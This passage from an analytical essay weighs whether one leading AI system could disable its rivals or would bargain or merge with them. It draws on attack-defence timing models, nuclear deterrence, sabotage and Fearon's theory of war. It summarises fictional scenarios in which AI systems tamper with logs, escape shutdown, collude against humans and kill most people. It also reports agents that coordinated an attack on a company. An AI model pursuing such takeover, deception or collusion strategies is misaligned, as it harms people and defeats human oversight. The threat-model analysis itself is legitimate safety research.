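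By November 2026, OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had checked. Epoch's index also has no score for Google DeepMind's unreleased AI co-mathematician. Outsiders know that these systems exist, but they would have much more trouble noticing a lead that a company kept secret. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

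### The "singleton fallacy"

Grogan's "singleton fallacy" is the belief that one company will build artificial general intelligence first, stay ahead through scale and rent it to everyone else. He thinks this belief relied on four assumptions that have all failed: that large training runs give a lasting advantage, that their cost keeps competitors out, that governments won't interfere, and that general intelligence will come from one large model rather than from many components working together.

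The record supports Grogan's first assumption more than his second. No model since GPT-4 has kept a long lead, and followers have matched old leaders with much less computing power. But he exaggerates when he calls the competing models roughly equal. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most developers also still cannot afford the most expensive training runs.

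For the third assumption, Grogan points to two events in February 2026. On the 27th the American government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its systems. A day later OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of War. Grogan thinks the government wants several suppliers so that it never depends on one, which would be a reason to expect several systems to last. But he also predicts a separate, classified branch of AI whose abilities outsiders can't see or measure. If he is right, the most capable system might not appear in any public ranking, and turnover among commercial models would be an even poorer guide to who was ahead.

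The fourth assumption matters little for how many systems would win, because many components can work together as one competitor, as the models do in Carlsmith's imaginary company.

Grogan uses "singleton" to mean a company with a monopoly, while Bostrom uses it to mean an agency that no rival can challenge. Competition between companies for customers is weak evidence about how AI systems would compete for control. When a company loses first place on an index, it keeps its staff, its chips and usually its access to what the new leader sells, so it can try again a few months later. In a contest for control, the leader might use its advantage to stop the others from trying again. The 17 models that took first place after GPT-4 were not in such a contest, so the changes in first place don't show that a leader would fail to win one.

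Customers may also barely notice differences that would matter in a conflict. On Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, Claude Fable 5.2 and the nine-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 1,503 points in late November 2026, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the best Chinese model by 39 points, so people would prefer its answer only about 56% of the time. In AISI's simulated attack, by contrast, the best closed models nearly completed all 32 steps, while GLM-5.2 matched a model from seven months earlier.

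Turnover among products is least informative about systems that improve themselves. The companies in Epoch's record still relied on people to direct most of their research and could learn from one another between releases. A system that did its own research in private could improve several times before a rival had anything to copy. The record can't rule this out because it covers a period when AI had probably not yet begun to sustain its own progress.

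The data are a better guide to the starting positions. If an intelligence explosion began under conditions like those of 2026, the leading company would probably be weeks or months ahead of its nearest rivals, not years, unless it had hidden a much larger lead. In Bostrom's example, a system needs a three-month lead to become superintelligent before its rival reaches the crossover, and some of the observed lags are shorter than that while others are longer. Patell and Guest add that even if only one country had powerful AI, it might not gain a decisive advantage, because it would first have to limit the harm its enemies could do in retaliation to a level it could accept.

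## Whether a leader could disable its rivals

A lead of weeks or months would settle the contest only if the leader could use it before its rivals were able to protect themselves. In their draft, *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this into a comparison of times. Their model has two power-seeking AI systems and four durations:

- Takeoff time ends once a system is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
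- The lag separates the starts of the two takeoffs.
- Attack time is how long the leader needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the follower needs, once its own takeoff is over, to plan and complete a defence.

An attack is anything that permanently removes the other system's power if that system has not finished its defence. The leader attacks and the follower defends itself, each as soon as it can.

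Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader strikes after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is safe after the lag, plus its takeoff time, plus its defence time. The leader therefore wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time.

The model gives both systems the same takeoff time, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the follower is 10 days behind the leader, an attack takes 12 days and a defence takes 5. The leader finishes its attack on day 12, but the follower can't start its defence until day 10 and finishes on day 15, so the leader wins even though attacking takes more than twice as long as defending. The result is the same whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. The follower survives only if defending is faster than attacking by at least the length of the lag.

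The leader is certain to win if an attack takes less time than a defence, however short the lag. It is also certain to win if an attack takes less time than the lag, because the leader then strikes before the follower has completed its takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. This person might give a 90% chance that the lag is the longest of the three times and a 2% chance that the defence is. The leader wins in both cases, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. In the other 8%, the attack takes longest, and the leader wins only if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack.

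### How slow an attack could be

Nobody knows any of these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give two examples that treat each time as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation (SD). The SD measures how far the true value is likely to be from the average. The leader wins if the margin, which is the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time, is above zero.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Average margin | Chance of one winner |
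|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | 57 | Almost 1 |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | −12 | About 0.003 |

In the second example, the standard deviation of the margin is the square root of 3² + 3² + 1², or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the margin is more than 12 (2.75 standard deviations) above its average, which happens about three times in a thousand.

The leader's success goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible because the examples use different averages and allow very little uncertainty. The lags measured in 2026 give a rough idea of a more realistic case. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, or 120 days. If a follower that far behind needed 3 days to defend itself, any attack that took less than 123 days would succeed, so the leader could spend almost the whole four months preparing.

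Allowing for more uncertainty makes the result less abrupt. The next table keeps the lag at 120 days and the defence at 3 days, but gives both the lag and the attack time a standard deviation of 30 days.

| Average attack time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% |
| 60 days | 93% |
| 90 days | 78% |
| 120 days | 53% |
| 150 days | 26% |
| 180 days | 9% |

A leader's closest rival may be much less than four months behind, since the top American companies have often released comparable models within weeks of each other. With a lag of three weeks and the same three-day defence, the attack would have to take less than 24 days. A leader whose attack took two months could disable the open-weight followers but not its nearest competitor. These lags come from comparing products on benchmarks, and the lag between two takeoffs could be longer or shorter.

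Slowing everyone down can help the follower. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader barely wins, because the follower would not be safe until 101. If a shortage of computing power makes both the attack and the defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the follower is safe after 126. The follower benefits because the attack gets slower while the lag stays the same. A shortage that also delayed the follower's takeoff would lengthen the lag and might cancel the benefit.

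### Why Bostrom thinks takeoff matters

Bostrom's example of a six-month lead depends on progress speeding up sharply near the end of takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff makes no difference in their model, because it changes neither the lag nor the time an attack or a defence takes.

This result comes from assuming that a finished defence stops any attacker, however capable. That is hard to believe when the attacker is far more capable than the defender. In the earlier illustration of accelerating progress, a leader that stayed four months ahead was 1.8 times as capable as the follower at the start and 58 times as capable after 18 months. Defences that would hold against the leader at the start might be useless against it 18 months later.

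Economists who study conflict often use formulas that calculate each side's chance of winning from its strength. In the simplest one that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, a side's chance equals its share of the computing power that both sides devote to the conflict. With the capability figures in place of computing power, the leader's chance is 64% at the start and 98% after 18 months. The leader is four months ahead at both points, so the shape of takeoff matters a great deal in this model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this and leave open which kind of model is more accurate.

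Fast progress could also help the leader under the same formula, because more capable systems would presumably plan both attacks and defences faster. In the example with a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the leader loses. If both systems worked three times as fast, the attack would take 10 and the defence 1, and the leader would win because 10 is less than 15 plus 1.

Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both systems. If the follower's developers spend an extra month on safety tests before release, the leader gains a month in which to attack, and if the leader's developers run those tests, the leader loses a month. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that aligned systems may be slightly less capable than misaligned ones because alignment adds constraints. In that case, a careful developer would need a longer lead than a careless one to end up in the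 same position.

### Whether the leader would try

The basic model has the leader attack automatically. In a more detailed version, the leader compares what it expects to gain by attacking with what it expects to gain by leaving its rival alone. It attacks if

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking,

where p is the chance of success as the leader sees it.

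Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader, not attacking is worth 50 and a failed attack is worth 40. The leader attacks if it thinks the chance of success is above one in six. If failure would bring heavy retaliation, so that a failed attack is worth 0, the chance has to be above one in two. If the leader can already get most of what it wants while sharing the world, so that winning is worth only 60 and a failed attack is still worth 40, the threshold is also one in two.

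Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think winning would usually be worth far more than the alternatives, partly because a rival left alone might overtake the leader and attack it. They therefore expect the leader to attack unless it would lose a lot by failing. The follower should defend itself whenever that has any chance of helping, because it would lose everything if defeated and gives up relatively little by defending itself.

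Developers could try to change these values by building systems that care much less about the distant future, so that ruling it alone would be worth little more than sharing it. Trade between systems with different strengths would also make a failed attack worse for the attacker, since the victim could refuse to trade afterwards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider such measures more practical than trying to shorten the lag. However, developers would have to solve the alignment problem to give the leading system the values they intended.

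The follower could also attack, but it would have to strike before the leader finished a defence. Its lag plus its attack time would therefore have to be shorter than the leader's defence time. It would also have no defence of its own if the leader struck first. A follower that knows it is behind should therefore rarely attack.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

A system might be sure that it and its rival are six months apart but not know which is ahead. Suppose an attack takes two months and a defence takes one. A system that knew it was leading could count on winning, but one with even odds of being behind has at most a 50% chance. It also has more reason to worry about being attacked, and so to spend its effort on defence.

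Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that uncertainty about who leads makes it more likely that several systems survive. Companies already create some of this uncertainty by keeping their best models private. But with these figures, a follower's defence would come too late if the leader attacked, since two months is less than seven. The uncertainty would protect the follower only by making the leader hesitate, and the leader might learn through spying that it was ahead.

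They also suggest keeping each system ignorant of its rivals' abilities, so that it can't be confident of winning. This could backfire if the systems could bargain, because rivals often agree more easily when they know each other's strength.

To be the only survivor, a leader has to beat every rival before that rival is safe. If it had an independent 90% chance of beating each one, it would have a 59% chance of beating all of five rivals and a 35% chance of beating all of ten. Dividing its effort among them would also slow each attack.

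The chances might not be independent, though. Many rivals could use the same chips, cloud provider or security software, so a single flaw could expose all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect systems with different weaknesses to be harder to eliminate as a group. But they have reservations about adding competitors, because more projects would make it harder for people to agree not to build such systems, or to detect and stop dangerous ones.

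### Assumptions behind the short formula

Besides the assumption that a finished defence always works, three others have a large effect on the result:

- There is only one round. A real leader whose first attack failed could look for another weakness. It could also defeat a weak rival first and use the captured computers against a stronger one. On the other side, a follower might recover from backups, and then the first attack would not have been permanent.
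- The systems can't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the follower could trust a leader that would still gain by attacking after the follower had made concessions. If the leader could commit itself to a deal and expected to gain from trade, more than one system might survive.
- The follower starts its defence only after its takeoff. In reality, its developers could begin years earlier by finding and repairing weaknesses in their own software.

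An early start on defence could make up for a long lag. With a lag of 120 days, an attack time of 60 and a defence time of 3, an unprepared follower would finish its defence 63 days too late. To survive, it would have to finish within 60 days of the end of the leader's takeoff, when its own system would still be 60 days from completing takeoff. People and less capable AI systems would therefore have to build a defence strong enough to stop the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think automatic repair of software flaws might help, and the same work would make it harder for a misaligned AI to take power from people.

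### Attack and defence in computer networks

The main evidence that attacks may take less time than defences comes from cybersecurity. An attacker needs to find one weakness that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly all of them. But extra investment by both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), on which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw.

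Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side finds the same number of them at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds.

| Flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Investment by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half of the flaws, then helps the defender. But even when each side finds 90 of 100 flaws, the attacker still has about nine ways in and may need only one, so in this simple case the defender is safe only when it has found essentially all the flaws.

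The result depends on the assumption that both sides search for flaws at random. If both find the easiest flaws first, a defender that searches as hard as the attacker will already have repaired whatever the attacker finds. A defender can also read and rewrite its own source code, which an outsider usually can't. A superintelligence might therefore reach the stage where defence has the advantage much sooner than human security teams do.

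AI systems have recently become much better at cyberattacks. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, the best closed models nearly completed a long simulated attack on a company's network. This suggests that attacks on systems defended by people are getting faster, but it doesn't show how long an AI would take to break into a system defended by another AI of similar ability.

Some evidence also suggests that a lead can help defenders. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that then had about five months to repair flaws before others could look for them with a similarly capable model. But in this case the leader was willing to help others defend themselves, which a system trying to eliminate its rivals would not be.

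Permanently disabling a rival also takes much more than breaking into its network. If breaking in takes two days but removing the last hidden copy takes a year, the attack time in the model is a year. The cyber evidence supports short times for breaking in much better than for the whole attack.

### Rivals inside nuclear-armed states

A rival AI system will probably run in data centres on some country's territory. If that country can rebuild them, the leading system has to stop it, perhaps by force. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein designed their model for conflict between AI systems and think ordinary models of war would be better for conflict with people.

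In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the claim that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They point out that the state would have to remove its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation, because even a state sure of winning a war might not start one if it expected to lose a major city. Its military capability would also have to jump very quickly, or other states could keep up or intervene. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if superintelligence met these conditions, but they don't try to show that it would.

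The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a leader could disable its rivals. He writes in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that a state could escape retaliation only by destroying or disabling all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy used them, or by building an almost perfect defence against them.

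To disarm a rival, a leading AI system would have to find and destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same time. If there were 200 such targets and each strike had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 13%. Even at 99.9%, at least one target would survive almost one time in five. The rival could make the task harder with decoys and random movements. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so even a superintelligence might have no reliable way to estimate the odds.

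Cyberattacks might disable the weapons instead. Fearon thinks states could make this much harder by isolating their nuclear systems more thoroughly from other networks and by using random codes that exist only on paper. An attack that cut the links between commanders and their weapons would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

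A nearly perfect defence would face similar problems. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm tracking sensors. States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. According to Fearon, better defences would encourage more such efforts.

He also doubts that economic dominance would be enough. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. So even a country that produced most of the world's output might be unable to conquer a much smaller nuclear power.

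Fearon's argument is strong against any plan that requires thousands of machines to work perfectly on the first attempt, but weaker against an attack on the people who control the weapons. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or extort a country's political leaders, though he considers mass mind control fanciful. The attacker might need only to mislead or bribe a few people, which would be much easier than controlling everyone.

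His argument is also about states that use AI, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own goals. A government can be deterred by threats to its cities because it cares about them. A misaligned system might care only about its computers and copies, in which case the threat of retaliation would deter it only if it endangered those, or the people and power stations the system still needed. If the system were spread across many countries, those retaliating might not know where to aim.

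Nuclear weapons could protect a country from invasion without protecting the AI systems inside it. A government would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over a data centre that stopped working for unclear reasons. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that threats of punishment work badly against attacks that can stay secret, such as hacking and sabotage. A leader might be able to disable a rival system for a while. To stop the country from building another, the leader would have to keep repeating the attack or gain influence over the government. Each new attack would make secrecy harder.

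### Attacks on the leader

If a lead might let one side win, its rivals have a reason to act first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predict that rivals would sabotage any state that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. They expect spying and cyberattacks first, then strikes on data centres if those are not enough. They think the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking such dominance.

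In the terms of the lag-attack-defence model, sabotage adds a delay to the leader's side. The leader now wins only if

attack time + delay < lag + defence time.

With a lag of 120 days, an attack time of 60 and a defence time of 3, delaying the leader by more than 63 days would save the follower. Saboteurs would only have to set the leading project back by about two months, not destroy it, and they could try again if the leader recovered too quickly.

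The leader can use the same method. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a side with a large enough lead in AI could interfere with its adversaries' AI development and build an economic and eventually a military advantage. Delaying the follower's takeoff by two months would cancel a two-month delay to the leader's own project. The lag is therefore partly a result of the conflict, although the basic model treats it as fixed beforehand.

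Katzke and Futerman explain why a nuclear-armed state might take the risk of attacking. An all-out war would be as bad for it as letting a rival win, but it might hope that a limited attack, such as a cyberattack or conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, would lead only to a limited war. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

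Stealing the leader's research would be safer for rivals than attacking. Katzke and Futerman argue that poor security would let rivals copy the leader's work and keep pace, while security good enough to prevent theft would give them a stronger reason to attack. Concentrating the project in a few well-guarded places would also make it easier to destroy in a single strike.

They think a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far it had got, or expected to win themselves. They think secrecy is unlikely to work because a large project uses a lot of electricity, equipment and staff. IAPS likewise expects China to follow American progress closely.

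Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would strike. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research. The disagreements they cite include *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

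Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes would remove much of the reason for attacking the leader, but only if governments shared them. Mueller stresses that political leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A state that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might attack as readily as one that was right. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

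Uncertainty about who is ahead could have opposite effects on AI systems and states. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, it makes an AI system less willing to attack. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the RAND collection that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress is dangerous because states may misjudge one another. She thinks faster and more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

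Waiting for clear evidence would reduce the risk of attacking by mistake but leave less time to act. In the illustration of accelerating progress, the leader's advantage grows about eightfold between months 15 and 18. A government that spent those three months confirming a warning and agreeing on a response would have to sabotage a much stronger system than the one it had detected.

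## Whether rival systems would fight, bargain or merge

Even an AI system that could defeat its rivals might do better by making a deal with them. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, and both know this before it starts. They could agree on roughly the division that a war would have produced and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes why wars happen anyway as the central puzzle about war. The prospect of a net gain doesn't explain why a country goes to war, because a settlement could leave both sides even better off.

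In his example, two players have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The possible deals favour whichever system is stronger. Suppose a leading AI system has an 80% chance of defeating its rival, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the disputed resources by going to war. After those losses, fighting would get the leader 70% on average and the rival 10%, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives the leader between 70% and 90%. The weaker system would survive with a much smaller share.

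This result assumes that the two sides can divide what they want and that they don't like gambling for its own sake. Bostrom's imaginary system that valued every extra acre as highly as the last would still prefer a deal, but a system that wanted complete control and had almost no use for half the world might not. A lottery could settle even that dispute. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Two evenly matched AI systems could toss a coin for the world, which would give each the same chance of getting everything as a war would, without the damage. But the loser would have to hand over its computers while it could still fight for them.

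### Bluffing and broken promises

Fearon thinks rational rivals fight mainly for two reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other side doesn't. If both players in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and they can't both get $80 out of $100. With these costs, no deal is possible once both put their chances of winning above 70%.

Two rational players with the same information should agree on the odds of winning, so they could in principle avoid war by telling each other what they know. But each could get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply believe the other. Even an AI system with good evidence of its strength might be reluctant to share it. If it had found a flaw in its rival's software, the obvious way to prove this would be to reveal the flaw, which the rival would then repair.

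The other reason is that a side may gain by breaking the deal later. Suppose a leader would have a 60% chance of winning a war today and a 95% chance in six months, and each side would again lose the equivalent of a tenth of the total by fighting. The follower can expect 30% from fighting today, so a lasting deal that gave it 35% would suit both sides. In six months, however, the follower's losses from fighting would exceed what it could expect to win, and the leader could demand everything. If nothing holds the leader to the original terms, the follower gets 35% for six months and then perhaps nothing, so it may do better to fight at once. Fearon argues that this inability to make a binding promise, rather than the change in power itself, causes preventive wars.

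Rapid AI progress would make the problem worse, because the balance of power could change within months. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose main model rules out bargaining, think both of Fearon's obstacles apply to power-seeking AI systems. They expect the leader's chance of winning to stay the same or rise over time, so anything the follower gives up makes an attack more attractive. They make an exception for systems built to tell the truth and keep their agreements, but such systems would no longer do whatever best served their other goals.

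The argument about concessions may not always hold. A follower that has given up half its computers is easier to defeat, but it also has less left to take, so the leader would be risking a war for a smaller gain. The argument also leaves out ways of enforcing a promise against a system that would like to break it. People who don't trust each other can still sign a contract because a court will enforce it, and AI systems would need something that did the same job.

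### Ways to make a promise binding

An AI system is software, so a rival might be able to examine it more closely than anyone can examine a politician. If two systems could read each other's code and confirm that the other would keep an agreement, they wouldn't need to trust each other. This would be very difficult with current models, because researchers only partly understand how a model's weights produce its behaviour.

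AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to, includes such an inspection. The American government orders two leading systems, Elara-3 and Agent-4, to examine each other. Each gets the other's complete memories and logs, and they run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3, which is aligned, becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its logs, and it points to suspicious things Elara-3 has done. The human scientists can't be certain which system to believe.

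Even a perfect inspection would cover only the copies that a system chose to show. It might also reveal weaknesses that the inspector could attack, or methods that the inspector could adopt. A leading system would have more to lose from this than one that was behind.

Two systems could instead make themselves depend on each other. In the same scenario, Agent-4 secretly helps Chinese hackers steal its weights, then meets Deep-1, the leading Chinese system. The scenario compares their arrangement to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout the Chinese company's operations. Neither can seize power alone, so both gain by cooperating. The arrangement would stop working as soon as one of them no longer needed the other.

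A more permanent solution is for the rivals to design a new system together and let it replace them both. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scenario from the same group, explains how this could work without trust. The two sides replace their own AI with the new one in stages, and each checks that the other is doing the same. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs the new system, as well as all of its rival's. Hiding a data centre would also be risky, because the new system would eventually run most of the cheater's own machines and would search for the hidden ones.

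Gradual replacement protects evenly matched rivals better than unequal ones. Suppose the leader has 300 data centres and the follower has 100. If the leader broke the agreement with 30% of the replacement complete, it would still control 210 data centres and face 190, made up of 90 it used to control and the follower's 100. If the number of data centres alone decided the fight, the follower would be safe only after the leader had replaced a third of its system. The leader could make the deal safer by going first, since it could replace part of its system and still be stronger than the follower, but it would do this only if it preferred the deal to winning.

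The rivals would also have to choose their successor's goals carefully. Suppose each wants as many resources as possible, and they tell the successor to maximise a weighted sum of their two goals, with 60% of the weight on one and 40% on the other. The successor would give all the resources to the first goal, because every unit would count for more there. To get a 60–40 split, the rivals would have to make the division itself part of the successor's goals. A weighted sum would work better if they wanted different things, for example if one cared mostly about the Earth and the other about space.

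Whatever goals the rival systems chose for their successor, they would have to solve the alignment problem to be sure it had them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think a method for making a superintelligence follow its developers' instructions could also make it follow a treaty. People could use the same method to correct the rivals, so the rivals would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

### The deal in *AI 2027*

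The "race" ending of *AI 2027* describes a contest between AI systems that ends in such a merger. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because DeepCent, a Chinese company, is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 and help it grow. The two systems pursue the same goals, so they count as one competitor.

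| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 2027 | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 and gives it more and more freedom. |
| Early 2028 | Agent-5 and the Chinese system DeepCent-2 agree to support each other's interests against people. |
| During 2028 | Each AI persuades its own country that the other is building terrifying weapons. Both countries let AI run new factories and give it a larger role in their armed forces. |
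| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop the arms race and replace both systems with Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together. |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill most of the survivors. |
| By 2035 | Its robots have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space. |

In the race ending of AI 2027, an arms race between the United States and China helps both countries' AIs, because frightened governments give them factories and weapons they would otherwise have kept under human control. The AIs don't want to fight each other, so they merge into Consensus-1, whose goals are a compromise between theirs. Governments wrongly believe that it wants both countries to flourish. People enjoy great wealth for several months, until Consensus-1 wants the land they are living on.

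Fearon's theory has difficulty explaining the agreement of early 2028. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman at the time. By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far beyond the best people in every field and has had the equivalent of a century to think in six months. A leader whose advantage is growing that fast should be tempted to wait and then take everything. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, calls the cooperation implausible because the two systems are so unequal and would struggle to negotiate.

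DeepCent-2 may have more bargaining power than its abilities suggest. It understands what Agent-5 is doing better than people do, and if it warned them while they could still switch Agent-5 off, both AIs might lose. DeepCent-2 also has growing influence over China's weapons, so defeating it could do serious damage. This gives Agent-5 reason to offer it something, though not necessarily much. *AI 2027* describes the Earth of 2035 as Agent-4's idea of utopia and doesn't mention what DeepCent-2 got.

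The scenario's dates were always uncertain. By its own account, the progress it places in 2027 could happen about five times faster or slower. In November 2025 its authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In early 2026, AI Futures Project again noted that 2027 was not its median forecast for superhuman AI, but called it "a top possibility". It expects much of its newer scenario to unfold similarly even if it takes place in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on the speed of takeoff than on when it starts.

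### Dividing space between three systems

In the newer scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each about a month behind. Agent-4 resists when the government tries to shut it down. It escapes and offers its services to countries that fear American domination. Together with Deep-2, an improved version of Deep-1, it gains control of weapons in several countries. Meanwhile, the United States puts most of its AI chips behind Elara-3, which soon overtakes both Agent-4 and Deep-2.

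Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world by force, and that waiting would lower that chance. They offer Elara-3 a deal, which it accepts. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3, on behalf of the United States and its allies, gets the remaining quarter and the Earth.

The weaker side therefore gets three-quarters of space. If Elara-3 had a 90% chance of winning a war and judged only by the average result, it should accept a quarter only if the harm from fighting would be as bad for it as losing at least 65% of the total. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts so little because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and because it would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. Its opponents are much more willing to take that risk. In Fearon's theory, too, a side's share depends on how much it minds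 fighting as well as on how likely it is to win. An aligned system could get worse terms than a misaligned one of equal strength because it cares about the people who would die.

The deal is also very hard to enforce. The three systems design their own Consensus-1, which has to run on most of the world's AI chips. To make cheating harder, manufacturers produce new chips that can run only Consensus-1, but making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until then, any of the three might break the agreement, and Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to win easily.

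For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. They cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model, and inspectors from several countries stay at the data centres. Intelligence agencies look for hidden chips, which they hope make up less than 5% of the total. The United States also has to watch for new biological weapons. Later, devices attached to the servers check what the chips are doing, so governments can reconnect the cables.

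Kokotajlo comments that these events seem a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen when his group role-plays such crises. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war. The scenario's main author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that protected many nations' interests, but he ran into problems with both. He isn't sure whether these problems reflect something about the world or the limits of his own imagination, since he borrowed the idea from *AI 2027*. Both stories end with a jointly designed system, but this is therefore weak evidence that real rivals would build one.

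### Cooperation between existing systems

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to cooperate. The incident shows that agents from one developer can coordinate on a large scale. It provides much less evidence about systems from rival companies, which may have different goals and more reason to suspect one another.

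Pricing programs are a closer comparison, because they often work for competing sellers. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. This can happen because the sellers compete repeatedly, so one that cuts its price gains customers only until the others do the same. But an AI system that permanently disabled its rival wouldn't face retaliation from it, so programs that cooperate over prices might still fight for control.

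Trivedi and colleagues expect even extremely capable systems to be bad at cooperating if developers keep training them as they do now. Most training and testing treats the world as if it doesn't react. For example, the questions in a benchmark don't change when a model gets better at answering them, but competitors often change their behaviour. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in what others do, the more reason they have to stop doing it.

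In their example, several AI reservation systems in San Francisco make bookings they may not need, to be sure of getting tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices because demand looks high. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done its job well. Making each system more intelligent might only make this happen faster.

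This is an argument rather than a test of advanced AI, and developers could train systems against opponents that adapt. But it shows that rivals may fail to agree on a deal even when they can make binding promises. In Fearon's $100 example, both players prefer every split between $30 and $70 to a war, but they disagree about which split to choose. If each insists on $60, they may fight even though dozens of splits are acceptable to both, and neither can work out which one to accept just by being better at solving problems.

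Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society chooses good arrangements and avoids bad ones. Sellers who keep prices high at their customers' expense are not cooperating in this sense. AI systems could therefore be good at working together against people and still bad at avoiding conflicts that harm everyone.

### One system to enforce the peace

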